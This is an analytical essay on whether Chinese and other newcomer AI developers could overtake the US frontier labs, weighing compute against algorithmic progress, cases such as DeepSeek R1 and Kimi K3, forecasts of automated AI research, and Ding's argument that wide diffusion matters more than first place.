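Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, although the company argues that compute decides the contest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Kaplan wrote that capabilities had grown mainly through algorithmic progress over the past few years, which made training compute a poor guide to what a model can do.

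Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

Many companies could manage a training run of 10²⁶ operations. About 32,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would finish it in three months. By the middle estimate, smugglers brought twenty times as much computing power as these chips provide into China through 2025.

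The loss figures also show how much a new method can add to an existing model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The improvement came from reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason at length. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

Methods account for most of the recent progress by other estimates too. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that their share is 60% to 80%. Arithmetic gives a similar answer. If methods improve sixfold a year and the supply of compute grows 3.3-fold, methods contribute about 2.6 doublings a year and compute about 1.7, so methods account for 60% of the combined doublings.

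But Kaplan's figures don't show that a company with few chips can produce such methods. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A final run that uses little compute may depend on thousands of earlier trials that used a lot. Kaplan's claim is also only about "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

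Anthropic also has a political reason to publish low figures. Several American laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and since June 2026 the company has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵. This may explain why Anthropic chose to reveal the figures, but it is no reason to think they are false.

### How large an idea would have to be

The figure of sixfold a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

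capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained all the models in a generation by the same recipe. This gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

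e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute is worth

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months of progress in methods. A newcomer with a tenth of a leader's compute would draw level if it found one idea that made its compute ten times as effective.

An idea that brings a tenfold improvement cancels a tenfold gap by definition, whatever the field's yearly rate of progress. But such an idea would be unusual, because one company would have to find all at once what the whole field normally finds in 15 months.

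The 15-month estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, depending on which Llama generation they used. At the fiftyfold rate, a tenfold gap equals only seven months of progress. When they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the rate was about ninefold, which makes the gap just over a year.

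The example also assumes that the newcomer already has all the leaders' other methods, although most followers are some months behind. It assumes that the idea saves compute everywhere, including in experiments and reinforcement learning. If the idea saves compute only in pretraining, the newcomer can still run just a tenth as many experiments as the leader. Finally, the example assumes that the leaders don't find or copy the idea first.

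The most doubtful assumption is that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues adopted it because they lacked the data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gains may depend on scale, in which case they have helped developers with more compute the most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A newcomer that can afford only small tests might discard such a design.

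A newcomer may not need an idea that helps as much as ten times the compute, because followers have already made up much of their compute shortage by copying and distillation. On Epoch AI's scale, ten times the compute adds roughly nine points. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5, so an idea that helped as much as about three times the compute would have closed the gap.

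Some ideas are larger than that. Ho and colleagues score o1 0.51 units above GPT-4o, which by their formula equals about 20 times the training compute, or between 13 and 70 times using the individual Llama generations. Some of this probably came from other improvements in the months between the two releases, and o1 also uses more compute each time it answers. Even so, teaching models to reason was worth more than the whole gap in compute between a leader and a typical Chinese start-up, and the company that discovered how to do it, OpenAI, was itself a leader.

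Most improvements are much smaller. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the published designs and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better designs made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. A single design idea that made training ten times as efficient would therefore be a bigger improvement than all the designs published in that period combined. But the largest runs in the test used only 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han think the main value of new designs was to make very large runs possible at all. The test also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the biggest recent jump took place.

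Catching up with an existing model is easier than inventing a better one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold in a year. One critic replies that the figure depends on models like Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, so others could match those models with less. Even if the figure is right, it applies to matching an old model, and a newcomer has to beat the current best model to take first place.

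### More developers, more chances

Gul argues that having dozens of developers makes China more likely to surprise people, and that the failure of one or two would not remove it from the competition.

Some invented numbers show why this is plausible. Suppose that each of 20 Chinese developers has a 2% chance of a major discovery in a given year, and each of the three American leaders has a 5% chance. The probability that at least one Chinese developer succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For the American leaders, the probability is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

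This argument treats the developers as independent, but many of them build on the same open models and read the same papers. It also assumes that discoveries depend on the number of teams. If they depend instead on the compute used for experiments, the number of companies sharing it hardly matters, and the United States, with seven times China's AI compute, should make about seven times as many discoveries.

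The history of the field supports the second assumption better, since the biggest inventions have come from companies with plenty of compute. But a few famous cases aren't enough to show which assumption is right, and DeepSeek has produced more good ideas than would be expected from its share of the world's chips.

Gul expects different Chinese companies to be best at different things, but does not predict that one will take first place overall. He thinks none may ever beat the American leaders on every measure. This is a weaker claim than the view needs, but it fits the record so far much better.

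### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 was the first open-weight model to come close to o1 at long reasoning, and DeepSeek published the method along with the weights.

The low cost got the most attention. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million. That sum covers the use of the chips, but not the earlier experiments, the staff, or the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Still, R1 probably took about a tenth as much training compute as o1.

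DeepSeek claimed to be level with o1 or slightly ahead. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives the published scores:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

These differences are too small to mean anything. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points.

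R1 was slightly behind o1 across many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives R1 139 points, with a likely range of 135 to 141, and o1 142. No other model scored as high as R1 at the time, which made DeepSeek the second-best developer. Meta had far more chips, but its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 when it appeared in April. This is good evidence that a small company with better methods can beat a rich one, though the comparison favors R1 because Maverick was not a reasoning model.

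Investors reacted as if much more had changed. By Gul's figure, R1 wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. They feared that good models would no longer need so many expensive chips, but spending on chips and data centres rose instead.

DeepSeek held second place for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By July, six months after R1, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic had models that scored higher than DeepSeek's best, and the top score had risen by more than six points. Alibaba passed DeepSeek in the last week of that month. R1's lasting effect was on openness and price, because any developer could now download a reasoning model and learn from its reasoning.

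### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 Sparks $30B Valuation Race* (2026), it has 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them at a time. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that two design changes made the model more efficient and better at long programming tasks.

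Much of K3's advance may have come from its size. scaling01 cites a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models had about 1.5 trillion parameters, and takes the remark to refer to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. If that is right, Moonshot used a model almost twice as large to match Opus 4.8. That is impressive for a start-up, but it isn't an efficient new method that would let a company do without chips.

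It is unclear how much Kimi K3 cost to train. Customers paid much less for it than for American models but more than for other Chinese models, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

Moonshot said that K3 approached Claude Fable 5, a more careful claim than some of its admirers made. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and that none tested hacking, biology or very hard mathematics.

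Outside testers agreed that K3 was strong. It ranked first on the Arena site's test of building web pages, second overall on tests by the company Vals AI, and third on the Artificial Analysis index. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill could matter more than a ranking, because faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

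Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". That was about right on the Artificial Analysis index, but K3 was still four to five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

A newcomer could briefly top a ranking because of timing, without a breakthrough. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Moonshot's K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 just 37 days before K3. If Moonshot had finished K3 in early June, it would have held first place on the index, one of the most popular rankings. Its lead over the American models then on sale would have been small and would have ended within days or weeks.

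Shares moved much as they had after R1. Nvidia lost $111 billion of market value overnight, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面K3，撕裂全球AI溢价叙事*. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that one analyst cut $314 billion from estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's value, and that shares in the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC rose by up to 5.4%. The $314 billion is the least certain of these figures, since neither company had a market price at the time.

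Gordon (2026) suggested in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that K3 might undermine the belief that American companies could stay ahead by outspending Chinese ones on compute. It later emerged that Moonshot had relied heavily on Nvidia chips outside China, which considerably weakens that reading. The fall in valuations didn't last, and by November investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each.

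Moonshot's position held up better than DeepSeek's had, at least until the autumn. Its improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index before the tests changed in late October. By early December it was twelfth, according to 凤凰网. Harder tests caused part of that fall, and new American models caused the rest.

### Surprises in popularity and single skills

Few people expected the phone maker Xiaomi or the food-delivery company Meituan to build a good language model, but both newcomers quickly found users on OpenRouter. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models there within weeks of its release in June 2026. Gul calls this release Meituan's entry into the field, although, judging by the version number, the company had probably started earlier. Neither company has come near first place on a broad test of capability.

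ByteDance has a better claim to a breakthrough. Its Seedance model makes some of the most convincing video of any AI system, and a Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise alarmed Hollywood in early 2026. ByteDance paused the model's worldwide launch after film studios threatened to sue. A newcomer can evidently reach the top in one skill, but leading in video doesn't make a company better at programming or research, the main areas of competition.

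### Newcomers outside China

The clearest upset in the field's history came when OpenAI overtook Google. In December 2021 Google's best model, GLaM, scored 109 on Epoch AI's index, and a month later OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 105. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, scored 119, while Google's PaLM, announced a few weeks later, scored 115. The margins of error on these early scores are wide, but Google did not have the top score again until Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024.

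Google had more money and more chips in 2022, and its own researchers had invented the transformer. OpenAI overtook it by building on that published idea and training its models to follow instructions. The case shows that a richer company can lose first place and need two years to regain it. But OpenAI had Microsoft's support, so the case isn't evidence that a company with little compute can win.

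Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, is the most successful recent newcomer. Its Claude 2 was nearly seven points behind GPT-4 in July 2023, and seven months later its Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher than GPT-4. Experienced staff and billions of dollars from investors explain this progress at least as well as any single discovery.

The table compares the scores of newcomers' models with the best score at the time. The scores come from Epoch AI, except for Kimi K3's provisional score, which scaling01 calculated.

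| Model | Date | Score | Best earlier model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral, France) | February 2024 | 120.9 | GPT-4, 125.8 | −4.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic, US) | February 2024 | 126.6 | GPT-4, 125.8 | +0.8 |
| R1 (DeepSeek, China) | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, 142.3 | −3.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral, France) | May 2025 | 134.9 | o3, 146.8 | −11.9 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 147.4 | o3-pro, 148.8 | −1.3 |
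| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba, China) | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3-pro, 148.8 | −3.5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | July 2026 | 155.5 | Fable 5, 160 | −4.5 |

The top score rose by about one point a month during 2025, so each point of difference between that year's models represents a lag of roughly one month.

Apart from Anthropic, xAI came closest to overturning the ranking. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 was just over a point behind OpenAI's best model. xAI got there by using an enormous amount of compute, so a newcomer with enough money can evidently reach second place without a breakthrough. Staying there is harder, and xAI had fallen out of the leading group by late 2026.

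Mistral, the strongest European developer on the index, started well and then fell further behind. It had less money than the American leaders, and its good early designs made up for that only briefly.

Several newer American and European companies are betting on a change of method. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to do research without selling products. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and its first product helped customers adapt other developers' open models. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs in Paris because he thinks language models are the wrong route and AI should learn how the physical world behaves. These companies fit the view better than most Chinese start-ups because their founders want to replace the leaders' methods, not just run them more cheaply. None was near the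 top of Epoch AI's scores by the end of 2025, or among the leaders it named in autumn 2026. A long research project may show little until it succeeds, so these results are only weak evidence about the companies' prospects.

### Who has held first place

Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2025, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose a dozen times. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set each new record. None of the records is Chinese, though some are partly British because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as both British and American.

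This was still true in late 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous best (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

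If each new record had a one-in-five chance of going to a Chinese developer, the probability of a run of 12 without one would be only 7%. With a one-in-20 chance, it would be 54%. The actual run of 12 is therefore strong evidence against the idea that Chinese companies regularly come close to first place by luck or invention, but it can't rule out a single large surprise in the next few years.

The better evidence against the view is that newcomers did not make the big jumps. Scaling01 sees at most two breaks in the trend of capabilities over about five years: the arrival of OpenAI's reasoning models in late 2024 and, less certainly, the improvement in agents that began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Neither came from making models larger, so methods did change the pace of progress. Chinese developers have surprised people with low prices, open weights and particular skills,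 but none has so far started a jump of this kind.

The State of AI Report predicts that a Chinese developer will take the lead. It sensibly defines this as taking first place on a major ranking of broad ability and keeping it through the ranking's routine updates, a standard that neither R1 nor K3 met.

Even that standard covers only models that outsiders can test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's own version of the index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. A newcomer could beat Fable 5.2 by five points, take first place in the public ranking and still trail Anthropic's internal model. To take the actual lead, it would need either a larger idea or a pause by the leaders. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work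 on security and safety. Six weeks is short compared with the present gap, but a longer pause by all three leaders would help any newcomer that didn't join it.

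## The view that the first to automate AI research will pull away

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders while people have done nearly all AI research. Some observers think that will change once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The developer with the best system would then improve its AI fastest, and a lead of a few months would grow instead of shrinking.

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a developer with more compute can run more automated researchers, so its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in compute stayed the same. It thought the effect was still modest but would probably become important within a few years. By December, 虎嗅网 had compared the American developers' head start to compound interest. In the extreme case, *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems develop their own successors without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has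 described a future of this kind in which only compute limits the pace of progress.

### How a lead could grow

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and automation doubles the speed of the leader's research but not the follower's. Over the next six months, the leader makes 12 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the follower makes six, so the lead doubles to 12 months.

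| Time since the leader sped up | Leader's position | Follower's position | Lead, in months of progress | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 30 | 12 | 18 | 9 months |

The last column shows the backward-looking lag that most published estimates give. It doesn't change for the first six months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. The gap in test scores, however, would start to grow immediately.

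In this example, the leader's speed doubles once and then stays the same. People who expect a runaway lead think the speed would keep rising, because faster research produces a better model sooner, and the better model speeds up research again.

Even so, accelerating progress doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. If the follower automates its research six months after the leader and gets the same benefit at each level of capability, it retraces the leader's path and stays six months behind. The difference in capability still grows, because each month now brings more progress. The lag grows only if the leader gets more out of automation than the follower does at the same level of capability, for example because it has more chips.

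### Forecasts for 2027

The best-known forecasts of automated AI research come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers chose to slow down substantially. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

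Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because of an outside assessment of Anthropic. It then tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
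| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the results that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they are not independent because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If that data overstates the effect of AI, most of the dates are too early.

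The group's expectations have also moved a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of AI taking over AI research during 2027, which the group then considered the most likely single year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure the group later raised to 75%. They now calculate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the story. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but when a forecast moves this much, its reliability depends on the latest evidence.

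### How much research Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes several measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies.

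凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated the findings on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

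None of the work reached complete autonomy. In more than 90% of it, Claude was at least a collaborator.

The obvious weakness of these measurements is that Claude rated itself. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them, which would help. The share of tasks Claude leads is also a poor guide to its share of progress, because the tasks that people still lead may be the ones that limit the pace of research. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The trend may well slow before then if Claude took over the easiest tasks first.

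### Whether Anthropic's progress has sped up

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing people at the company. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

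The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) puts recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, although other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

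METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. The part due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI would make it only 1.3 times as fast.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably also contributed in late 2025, but that changes in the growth of training compute can't explain the speed-up.

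Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for thinking that AI was the cause. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated in public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the company's research speed, while a private version put the central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible.

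Outsiders also have trouble seeing the acceleration because it shows up mainly in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, with Mythos, and no other change of pace.

A real speed-up at Anthropic doesn't yet show that the first company to automate AI research will pull away. If Anthropic were gaining much more from automation than its American rivals, it should be pulling away from them, but in early December its best model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI's scored 62. The growing American lead over China fits the view better, but the chip rule and the blocks on distillation could also be contributing to it.

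### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. 虎嗅网 reports that agent workdays per researcher rose from 0.5 in May to 5.7 by October, when the teams that train the models had reached eight.

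These are measures of effort, and an agent can work for days without achieving much. OpenAI says it met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September, a system that can do well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, several months after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman one.

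虎嗅网 contrasts the American figures with the position of Chinese developers but gives no automation figure for any Chinese company. The best clues are Kimi K3's skill at programming AI chips, which suggests that Moonshot had a useful research assistant of its own by July, and Anthropic's account of Alibaba using Claude to help build training infrastructure. Neither shows how much faster Chinese research has become.

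### How far chips limit the speed-up

AI can write an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for the people and AI systems doing the research. Suppose that better methods normally provide 60% of progress and growth in training compute provides 40%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve *m* times as fast:

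0.6 × m + 0.4 = 2, so m ≈ 2.7

Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case the speed of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With the same amount of compute, labour must then become about seven (2.7²) times as productive. Cotra estimates that the required increase was four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and is perhaps ten times now, because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to the required increase.

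Under the same formula, chips strongly limit research. If labour became a hundred times as productive, methods would improve ten times as fast and overall progress would be only 6.4 times as fast, even if good ideas did not get harder to find. The true limit could be tighter or looser, since nobody has measured how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the limit is already having some effect. Agent work per researcher rose more than elevenfold between May and October, but the number of experiments per active experimenter was only 1.68 times its 2025 level, and OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown. Some of the additional agent work went to other tasks, such as monitoring training runs and giving technical help. METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis.

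A limit set by chips would slow a follower more than the leader. Suppose two developers have equally good human staff, but one has a tenth of the other's compute. By Cotra's formula, the one with less compute finds new methods at √0.1, or about 32%, of the other's speed. If both then replace their staff with the same AI researcher, the number of copies each can run also depends on its chips. The developer with less compute now has a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the compute for experiments, so its speed falls to √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10%, of the other's. This is the best argument that automation would make the lag grow, but it ignores what the follower can copy and the possibility that its remaining discoveries are easier than the leader's.

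### What AI still does badly

Full automation requires AI to do all the important work, but its abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours. In November, Epoch AI found that the models it tested fell below the standard it expects of its own staff.

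Work that AI does badly can hold back the whole project. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, gives an example in which programming takes half of researchers' time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the amount of code could only double, because people would then spend all their time on the other work. Anthropic's code output has risen about eightfold, so either the other work has become faster too, or staff now produce a lot of code that they would not previously have thought worth writing. A reader replying to Kwa describes the second case from experience, saying that the team tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

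Choosing which ideas to pursue may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. OpenAI says people still set its priorities and decide which results to follow up, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its agents write. But Claude is improving at such choices. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

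These weaknesses are stronger evidence against full automation today than against its arrival in 2027. The leader can also gain while they remain, since a system that halves research time is valuable even if it needs supervision.

### Whether followers can use the leader's researcher

A developer that sells its best model also sells research help to its rivals. Any follower with access to the model can use it to write training code, design experiments and interpret results, and so benefits from the leader's progress without having to copy the model. The leader can prevent this by keeping its strongest model for its own staff, as Anthropic already does.

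Theft would get round that defence. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. The forecasters who expect the fastest acceleration therefore don't assume that the leader will keep the technology to itself. Anthropic evidently has a similar worry, since it said its redactions in METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

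A follower that stole the model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run about a tenth as many copies, and its research would speed up but remain much slower than the leader's. A single theft would also give it an equally good model only briefly, until the leader's researchers produced a better one.

### A newcomer that arrives first, or six months late

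If this view is right, a newcomer that automated research first could upset the ranking for longer than DeepSeek did with R1, because an automated researcher can keep finding new methods as competitors copy the earlier ones.

The newcomer would still need plenty of compute. By Cotra's formula, a company with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of its compute would need AI that made its staff ten times as productive just to find new methods as fast as a leader with no AI help. Anthropic may already have a tenfold gain, and such a newcomer would need a hundredfold gain to match it. A company that already has very large data centres, such as Meta or SpaceX, would need a much smaller advantage in automation than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

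Arriving six months late would set a developer back much more than it did with reasoning models. If the leader's research ran at twice the old speed over those six months, the newcomer's lag would grow by six months of progress at the old pace. With as many chips and equally good AI, the newcomer could then match the leader's speed, but it would need to copy the leader or find a better idea to catch up. With fewer chips, it would keep falling behind.

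The delay matters most if the forecasts for 2027 are right. Six months could then be enough to get from an AI that replaces the best researchers to one that beats top experts at nearly everything, so the leader might already have the second by the time a newcomer builds the first.

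## The view that wide use matters more than first place

Some political scientists think a country grows rich and strong by applying a technology in as many places as it can, and that it matters much less whether its own companies make the best version. They doubt that having the best AI model is worth a great deal, though people who disagree about which developer will have it usually agree that it is.

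Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the best AI model makes work 20% more productive wherever people use it, and a model six months older makes it 16% more productive. A country that uses the best model in a tenth of its economy gains 2%, while one that uses the older model in three tenths of its economy gains 4.8%. This assumes that the older model does the same jobs slightly less well. Using it widely gains nothing in jobs it can't do at all, so the more such jobs there are, the weaker the case for wide use over first place.

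### Ding on machine tools and chemicals

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University makes the fullest case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a *general-purpose technology*, one that nearly every industry can use, such as electricity, adds little to growth until it has spread through the whole economy. In his account, that spread takes a long time and requires many engineers who can adapt the technology to particular businesses. Many historians instead attribute the rise of great powers to inventing something first and then dominating the new industry.

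One of the main cases in Ding's book is the late nineteenth century, when Germany had some of the world's best chemists and led the chemical industry. Yet the United States became the most productive economy, which suggests that dominating a new industry is not enough. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did. Ding thinks training made the difference, because America's broad base of competent engineers mattered more than Germany's star scientists.

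Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at inventing things than at spreading them. His conclusion is the opposite of the common prediction that wide use will put China ahead. He divided the indicators in a well-known innovation index into two groups. China's average world rank was 13.8 for inventing, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading inventions, compared with 26.9 for the United States. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share.

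These figures predate the boom in language models, and China may have improved since. Ding also told the senators that China trailed by "years, not months" in language models. That looks too pessimistic, since Epoch AI found that the lag never exceeded 14 months from 2023 to 2025. Still, anyone who expects China to win by using AI more widely needs evidence that Chinese firms have overcome their slow start.

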